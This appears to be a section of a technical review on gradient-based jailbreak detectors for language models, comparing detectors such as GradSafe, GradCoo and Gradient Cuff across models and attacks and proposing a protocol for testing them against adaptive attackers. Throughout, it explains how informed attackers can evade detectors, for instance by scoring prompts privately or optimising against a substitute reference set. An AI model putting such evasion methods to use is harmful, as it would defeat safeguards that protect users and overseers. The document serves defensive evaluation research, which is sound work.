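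Fine-tuning an existing model mostly preserves the order. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 both come from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, so an unsafe gradient reference computed on one would run on the other without an error. It might work to some extent, but Vicuna's training changed how the model responds to harmful requests, which also changed its gradients. An operator would have to test the old reference before relying on it, and computing a new one takes only four backward passes.

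The operator has to select the slices again when the gradients change. Slice 500 of a new model may do something unrelated to slice 500 of the old one, and a different share of slices may have a gap above 1. The threshold depends on the typical similarity between prompts on the selected slices, so the operator also has to reset it by scoring benign prompts on the new model. This scoring takes most of the computation because it needs a backward pass for every prompt, or for every user message if the detector scores messages separately.

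Before reusing the texts, the operator should also check that the new model still refuses the harmful ones.

Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0205 for Llama 3.1 on synthetic conversations. To measure how badly thresholds transfer, they applied it to WildChat conversations scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It flagged 82.9% of them with single-message windows, 69.3% with three-message windows and 38.8% with all messages joined. They conclude that a threshold must be recalibrated for each model.

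The conclusion is reasonable given how the scores arise, but this experiment adds little support because it changed both the model and the benign data. With three-message windows, the synthetic threshold already flagged 90.9% of WildChat conversations on Llama 3.1, a higher share than on Qwen. To isolate the effect of the model, the experiment could have set the threshold on some WildChat conversations with Llama 3.1 and applied it to others with Qwen.

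### Rebuilt detectors on other language models

Rebuilding the reference doesn't guarantee that the detector will work. The MTK paper compares GradSafe's ROC-AUC across four chat models and ten types of attack. It gives GradSafe's usual gap threshold of 1, which suggests that its authors selected slices separately for each model, though it does not say so. The table shows five of the attacks and the mean over all ten. PAP prompts use persuasion, and TAP uses one language model to search for prompts that jailbreak another.

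| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GCG | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| TAP | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| PAP | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SAA | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mean of ten attacks | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

GradSafe did best on Llama-2, the model Xie and colleagues developed it on. On Mistral and Vicuna, attacks scored lower than benign prompts on average. SAA attacks lower the means considerably, but leaving them out does not change the order of the models. Weak safety training is a plausible reason for the result on Vicuna, which refused fewer than a quarter of the attacks in the Gradient Cuff experiments. It doesn't explain why GradSafe detected PAP prompts so much better on Vicuna than on Llama-2.

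Reversing the scores on a model with a ROC-AUC below 0.5 would not fix the detector. On Mistral, it would raise the ROC-AUC for SAA from 0.04 to 0.96 but lower it for GCG from 0.88 to 0.12, and an operator can't know in advance which attack a user will choose.

Yang and colleagues report better results for GradCoo on other models. They rebuilt its references on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-It and compared its F1 on XSTest with that of asking each model directly whether a prompt was safe. Across these two models and Llama-2, asking directly gave an F1 between 61.5% and 76.0%, and GradCoo's F1 was 11 to 33 points higher. The gain was 11.5 points on Qwen and 23.5 on Llama-2, so the 33 points must belong to Gemma. Gemma cannot have started at 76.0%, because adding 33 points would exceed 100%. If Llama-2 started at 67.2%, as in the main results, then Gemma started at 61.5% and Qwen at 76.0%,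 and GradCoo reached an F1 of about 88% on Qwen and 94% to 95% on Gemma.

Gemma's direct answers had an F1 of 61.5%, the same as flagging every prompt in XSTest, so the gain over them looks larger than it is. Yang and colleagues do not say how they chose the threshold for each model. If they chose it on XSTest, the F1 values are somewhat too high.

GradCoo's result on Qwen contrasts sharply with the ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.59 that Sheta and colleagues got with a rebuilt GradSafe, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect except the model. At a false positive rate of 10%, the rebuilt GradSafe detected 14.5% of the attacks with single-message windows. Joining all messages gave the highest ROC-AUC on Qwen but detected only 9.7% of the attacks, no better than flagging conversations at random.

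| | GradCoo, Yang and colleagues | GradSafe, Sheta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 200 short requests | 537 jailbreaks over several turns |
| Benign examples | 250 short questions | 2,000 real conversations |
| Harmful reference prompts | GradSafe's default pair | Unspecified set |
| Comparison | Unsigned gradients, unsafe and safe references | Signed gradients, unsafe reference, selected slices |
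| Text used for the loss | "Sure" | A separator followed by "Sure" |
| Scores per example | One | Usually the highest of several |
| Metric | F1 | ROC-AUC |

The results therefore do not show that GradCoo transfers to Qwen better than GradSafe does. Scoring XSTest with GradSafe on Qwen would help explain the difference. A high ROC-AUC would suggest that the conversations were the main difficulty. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the problem is how GradSafe compares gradients, since GradCoo can evidently separate the same prompts on this model.

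Sheta and colleagues conclude that the best window size depends on the model, because single messages worked best on Llama 3.1 while joined messages did better on Qwen. But the confidence intervals for the two settings overlap on Qwen, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even a real difference would matter little in practice, because neither setting separated attacks from benign prompts well enough to be useful.

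### Models that also read images

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* rebuilt GradSafe on two models that accept images, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It computed new gradients and selected new slices for each model but kept the cut-off at 0.25. For prompts with an image, the gradient depended on both the image and the text. The test contained equal numbers of harmful and benign examples from text-only and image datasets.

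| Model | Attacks caught | Benign examples flagged | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 96.9% | 64.9% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.1% | 44.7% | 0.72 |

An operator who rebuilds the gradients and slices but keeps the old threshold can get a high false positive rate, as happened here. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false positives but missed more attacks. The ROC-AUC values show that GradSafe had some ability to rank harmful examples above benign ones on both models.

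The paper's own detectors reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.98 on both models. One of them caught 94% of the attacks on LLaVA and flagged 10% of the benign examples. But these detectors were trained on about 2,000 labelled examples, and their thresholds were tuned on part of that data, while GradSafe used four reference prompts and a threshold meant for Llama-2. Recalibration would probably remove some of the gap in false positives. It would not remove the gap in ROC-AUC, which may be due as much to the labelled examples as to the use of activations instead of gradients.

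These results also make it harder to attribute GradSafe's failures to a particular model. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B is built on Vicuna, on which GradSafe's mean ROC-AUC was 0.38 in MTK's tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is built on a language model from the Qwen2.5 family, with which GradSafe did little better than chance on conversations. The comparison is loose because training on images changed both models. Still, differences of 0.37 and at least 0.13 between related models suggest that the choice of attacks and benign examples can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

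## Testing detectors against attackers who know about them

Most published tests of gradient-based detectors use attacks designed to get past a model's refusals, with no detector in mind. Once an operator deploys a detector, attackers can learn about it and change their prompts. Testing the detector under these conditions requires an adaptive attack, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to evade it and still get the harmful answer. Lin and colleagues list an attack called "Adaptive Attack", but it adapts only to the model.

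### Three levels of knowledge

An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the detector and tries only to stop the model from refusing. A method-aware attacker knows which detection method and model are in use, such as GradSafe on Llama-2, but not which prompts are in the reference set. A fully informed attacker also has the model's weights, the stored gradients and the threshold, and can compute any prompt's score before sending it.

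Testing a detector against attackers with one level of knowledge gives little evidence about attackers who know more, because they send different prompts. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the prompts that some attack produces. An uninformed attacker who sends one of them has a 5% chance of passing. A fully informed attacker can produce 100, score them privately, and send only the five or so that pass. A method-aware attacker can do the same with a substitute reference set, but the result depends on how closely the substitute's scores match the real ones. A detector that withstands a strong, fully informed attack, however, should also withstand attackers who know less.

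Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can make and whether they can see that a prompt was blocked. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this feedback by attacking Mistral-7B behind OpenAI's moderation filter, which classifies text and does not use gradients. The attacker knew nothing about the filter's internals. The standard attack stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful answer, and 28.4% of attempts succeeded with the filter in place. When the attack continued until an answer also passed the filter, 88.3% succeeded, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. Much of the filter's apparent protection therefore came from the standard attack stopping too early.

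### What an ordinary attack test measures

Padakandla and colleagues tested SafeQuant, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff against three automated attacks on Llama 3. None of the attacks was designed to evade a detector. PAIR, which the earlier comparisons did not include, uses one language model to keep rewriting a request until the target model complies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

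| Detector | WordGame, GCG | WordGame, PAIR | WordGame, AutoDAN | WildJailbreak, GCG | WildJailbreak, PAIR | WildJailbreak, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 35 | 38 |
| GradSafe | 5.34 | 83.44 | 19.87 | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| Gradient Cuff | 4 | 18.5 | 14.57 | 0 | 7 | 33.5 |
| SafeQuant | 0 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

On WordGame, the success rate under GradSafe ranged from 5% to 83% across three attacks, with an average of 36%. That average understates the risk, because even an attacker who doesn't know about the detector can try all three and succeed at least 83% of the time.

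GCG's low success rate probably doesn't show robustness. In the ordinary WordGame test, GradSafe missed 86% of the harmful prompts, which is about the same as PAIR's success rate. If GCG and AutoDAN started from similar prompts, they made those prompts much easier to detect. An attack that doesn't account for the detector can backfire, so a low success rate may mean only that the attacker chose a poor method.

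SafeQuant's results are better throughout, but it was trained on the same two datasets and appears to have had a higher false positive rate on WordGame. Three of the WordGame percentages exactly match a test of 151 prompts. With that many prompts, an observed success rate of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. These figures don't show how SafeQuant would perform against someone trying to evade it.

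### Published adaptive tests

Xie and colleagues report no adaptive test of GradSafe, and Sheta and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who optimise against the detector's score. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that GradSafe caught 71% of ordinary GCG attacks with a threshold set for 5% false positives. When a fully informed attacker optimised against GradSafe, the detector caught only 12% of attacks on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna.

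Hu and colleagues tested their detector, Gradient Cuff, against attackers who knew how it worked. They adapted three attacks and kept the threshold at the level that blocks 5% of benign prompts. Before adaptation, PAIR had 5 parallel runs of up to 12 rounds for each request, and GCG had 1,000 optimisation steps. The table gives the share of attack prompts that ended in a refusal, whether from the detector or the model.

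| Model | Attack | Ordinary version refused | Adaptive version refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | TAP | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% |

With 100 requests per attack, only the drop for PAIR on Vicuna is clearly larger than chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that Gradient Cuff is robust to adaptive GCG. But an informed attacker can always send the ordinary prompt, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never do worse than the ordinary one. Three of the six adaptive attacks changed the refusal rate by 1.2 percentage points or less, and one of those changes favoured the defender. We can't tell from these numbers whether the detector is robust to those attacks or the adaptation was weak.

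Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader, which grades prompts by the probabilities of numerical scores instead of gradients. One attack searched for text that would push a grading model towards letting a prompt through. None of its prompts got past SelfGrader, while 47.1% got past Llama Guard. Three other attacks revised their prompts in response to feedback, one of them with a limit of 200 queries per target. Their average success rate was 40 percentage points lower with SelfGrader than with Llama Guard.

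The paper is unclear about how much those three attackers knew. It says in one place that they received feedback from the detector, but in another it mentions feedback only from the target model. If they saw only the target model's replies, they could react to a blocked prompt but did not know its score. A detector that does well against such attacks could still fail against an attacker who can compute its scores.

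Once a defence holds, its developers have little reason to keep improving their attacks on it, unlike an outside team trying to break it. MTK's developers, for instance, designed the attacks on both their own detector and four rivals. On Llama-2, MTK caught 76% of the attacks, while the rivals caught between 0% and 28%. Differences in attack quality could explain part of that gap. The MTK paper also lists Gradient Cuff as robust to adaptive attacks but leaves it out of its own adaptive experiment, so the listing is not independent confirmation.

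Independent replication would also test how the developers summarise their results. MTK's developers report an average detection rate of 85% over 27 attack settings on Llama-2. In seven of those settings, at most 5% of the prompts jailbroke the model, and MTK caught all of them. Including attacks that rarely worked raises the average without showing that MTK stops attacks that do work.

### Does a secret reference set help?

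If the reference set is secret, an attacker who knows the detection method still lacks full information, but can build a substitute set. That substitute may be good enough if different sets produce nearly the same detector. GradCoo's results vary little between reference sets, which is good for reliability but may make secrecy less useful.

Two detectors can have similar overall performance but miss different prompts. Suppose the operator's detector and the attacker's copy each miss 10 of 100 attacks. If they miss the same ten, every attack that passes the copy also passes the real detector, but if they miss ten different ones, none does. The published spreads in AUPRC are consistent with either case, so the stability results alone do not show that secrecy fails to protect the detector.

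The earlier idealised model, in which any two harmful gradients have cosine similarity $r$, gives an idea of what to expect when the operator and the attacker each average the same number of prompts. Let $s$ be an ordinary harmful prompt's similarity to either average and $\rho$ the similarity between the two averages. If the attacker brings the prompt's similarity to the substitute down to 0 and changes nothing else about its gradient, its similarity to the operator's reference becomes

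$$\frac{s(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{1-s^2}}.$$

For $r = 0.25$, this gives:

| Prompts in each set | Similarity between the sets | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The score falls by a little over a third with two prompts in each set and almost to zero with fifty, although the attacker has never seen the operator's prompts. The calculation assumes that the attacker can change the gradient freely and still obtain the harmful answer, which may be difficult with real text. It also leaves out slice selection. The substitute would be less useful to the attacker if the two reference sets led GradSafe to select quite different slices.

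An operator might respond by rotating the reference set, so that attackers always work from an old one. The last column of the table also covers this case, with last week's set as the substitute. If each set has ten prompts, a prompt built to evade last week's set would score only 0.11 against this week's. Rotation would help more if the sets differed more, but then some would probably be worse detectors. Rotation could still be useful for checking logs, because a new set may flag a few old prompts that the previous one missed.

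Another defense is to keep several varied reference sets. If the detector picks one at random for each request, attackers can resubmit a blocked prompt until it passes. A prompt that passes a fifth of the sets has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. Checking every prompt against all the sets prevents this, but the operator must raise each threshold to keep the total false positive rate fixed. An attacker who removes what all harmful gradients have in common may still evade every set.

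None of the adaptive tests described above measured the effect of rotating or varying the reference sets. Zhang and colleagues regenerated SelfGrader's examples five times with little change in the results, and MTK's developers varied the source and size of their reference data, but both teams used ordinary attacks.

One experiment could measure the value of secrecy and rotation together. A tester would draw ten reference sets, build a detector from each, and run a fully informed attack on each detector. Every detector would then score the prompts from all ten attacks. Its results on prompts built against its own set would show how well a fully informed attacker does, and its results on the other prompts would show how well an attacker does with a substitute or outdated set. If 80% of prompts succeeded against the detector they were built for and 75% succeeded against the others, secrecy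 would add very little protection. A drop to 20% against the others would make secrecy useful, at least until the set leaked.

### Counting only harmful answers that get through

A detector can block many attack prompts without preventing much harm if the model would have refused those prompts anyway. Zhang and colleagues report the share of prompts that passed each detector and the share that both passed and jailbroke the model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for GradSafe. DrAttack splits a request into harmless-looking parts, MultiJail contains requests in Bengali, and ActorAttack uses conversations with several turns.

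| Attack | Prompts | Harmful answers, no detector | Prompts blocked by GradSafe | Harmful answers with GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 1,000 | 78 | 390 | 77 |
| GCG | 100 | 13 | 22 | 13 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 2 | 95 | 1 |
| DrAttack | 100 | 10 | 58 | 10 |
| MultiJail | 315 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| ActorAttack | 600 | 136 | 4 | 136 |
| Total | 2,215 | 253 | 595 | 251 |

GradSafe blocked 27% of the attack prompts but prevented only 2 of the 253 harmful answers. If blocking had been unrelated to whether an attack worked, GradSafe would have prevented about 43. It may mainly detect that the model is about to refuse, which would explain this pattern. The threshold may also have been too high for Llama 3, so a lower one might have caught more of the successful attacks.

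Multiplying the two rates can therefore give a misleading result. The MTK paper estimates undetected success as the attack success rate times the share of prompts missed. For its adaptive attack on GradSafe with Llama-2, that is 0.57 × 0.88, or 0.50. The true share could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.57, depending on which prompts GradSafe caught. For MTK, the estimate is 0.17 and the true share could be from 0 to 0.24, so MTK still misses fewer successful attacks than GradSafe. The possible error is larger when a detector catches about half of the prompts.

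Xin and colleagues count an attack on a complete system as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter where there is one, and a judge finds that the answer achieves the harmful goal. They used 417 harmful requests, 417 benign prompts on matching topics, and GPT-4 as the judge. When they tested DrAttack on Mistral-7B with OpenAI's filter, 67% of prompts succeeded against the model and 68% passed the input filter. Only 38% did both, compared with the 46% given by multiplying the two rates.

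Their main tables instead report pass rates over all prompts, whether or not the model complied. All of CodeChameleon's prompts passed GradSafe when the target was Vicuna, but the attack obtained a harmful answer only 12% of the time. Treating the pass rate as the success rate would overstate the attack's success about eightfold.

In the same study, GradSafe was much better at stopping successful attacks on Mistral than on Llama 3. On Mistral, it caught 87 of every 98 successful TAP prompts. One reason may be that the gradients came from a model other than Mistral. GradSafe flagged the same share of prompts from another attack, DeepInception, for six of the seven target models (15%). Two of those six were GPT-4 models, whose weights are not public, so GradSafe probably ran on a single open model throughout. A prompt that jailbreaks Mistral may still register as unsafe in a model with stricter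 safety training. Screening with a separate, stricter model could therefore make attacks harder, because the same prompt would have to get past both models.

GradSafe's results for ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests and places them in an innocent-looking task, are inconsistent. The paper's joint counts show that 82% of these prompts passed GradSafe and jailbroke Mistral, but its table of detection rates lists GradSafe as catching 75% of them.

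The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how replies are judged. Hu and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply was confused or harmless. An attacker who changes a prompt to evade a detector may lose part of the original request, and this method would not detect the loss. A judge that checks whether the reply fulfils the harmful request is better, although its error rate should be measured against human ratings.

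### A protocol for a fair test

A tester should begin by stating what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets, and how many attempts and how much computation are allowed. Reporting the attack's success rate at several budgets is better than reporting it at one, because if the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure mostly reflects where the tester stopped. The attacker should also be free to use any ordinary attack, so that adapting to the detector never lowers the measured success rate.

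Detectors should be compared at the same false positive rate, set on benign prompts that are not in the test. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. PromptGuard, one of the filters behind this claim, flagged 100% of benign prompts in a test without jailbreaks. OpenAI's o3 model is better evidence, because it detected most attacks while flagging 14% of benign prompts. GradSafe flagged 12% and Llama Guard 6%, so even these filters are not directly comparable.

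The tester should repeat the whole procedure with several independently drawn reference sets, selecting the slices, choosing the threshold and running the attack again for each one. The report should include the worst result as well as the average, because an average undetected success rate of 20% over ten sets could mean 20% for every set, or 100% for two sets and 0% for the others.

Tests of a detector should keep whole families of attack out of the reference prompts, the training data and the choice of settings. In their tests of unseen attacks, Padakandla and colleagues held out categories of harm but trained on the same form of jailbreak. Holding out a single attack is not enough either, because related attacks tend to give similar results. When Xin and colleagues tested GradSafe with Llama-2 as the target, it caught 73% to 96% of the prompts from three attacks in which a language model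 writes all or part of the prompt. It caught 15% to 26% of the prompts from three attacks that disguise the request, and none of CodeChameleon's. If a detector were tuned on PAIR and tested on TAP, the test prompts would closely resemble the tuning prompts. The held-out families should include conversations that escalate gradually, because published results on them conflict. Sheta and colleagues found that GradSafe did no better than chance on successful Crescendo attacks, but it caught 97% of the Crescendo prompts that Xin and colleagues aimed at two GPT-4 models.

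A test of the complete system should also measure delay on the operator's own hardware, since published figures for GradSafe differ widely. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per prompt. Xin and colleagues report 40.67 per Crescendo sample, but their table gives the unit as seconds and their text gives it as milliseconds. Seconds are more plausible, because the same list includes 7.22 for o3, a reasoning model that could not answer in seven milliseconds.

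After any change to the model, reference set, slices or threshold, the tester has to run the attack again with the new detector as its target. The old attack prompts were optimised against the old detector, so scoring them with the new one measures only how well the old attack transfers. The new detector could catch those prompts and still be as easy to evade as the old one.
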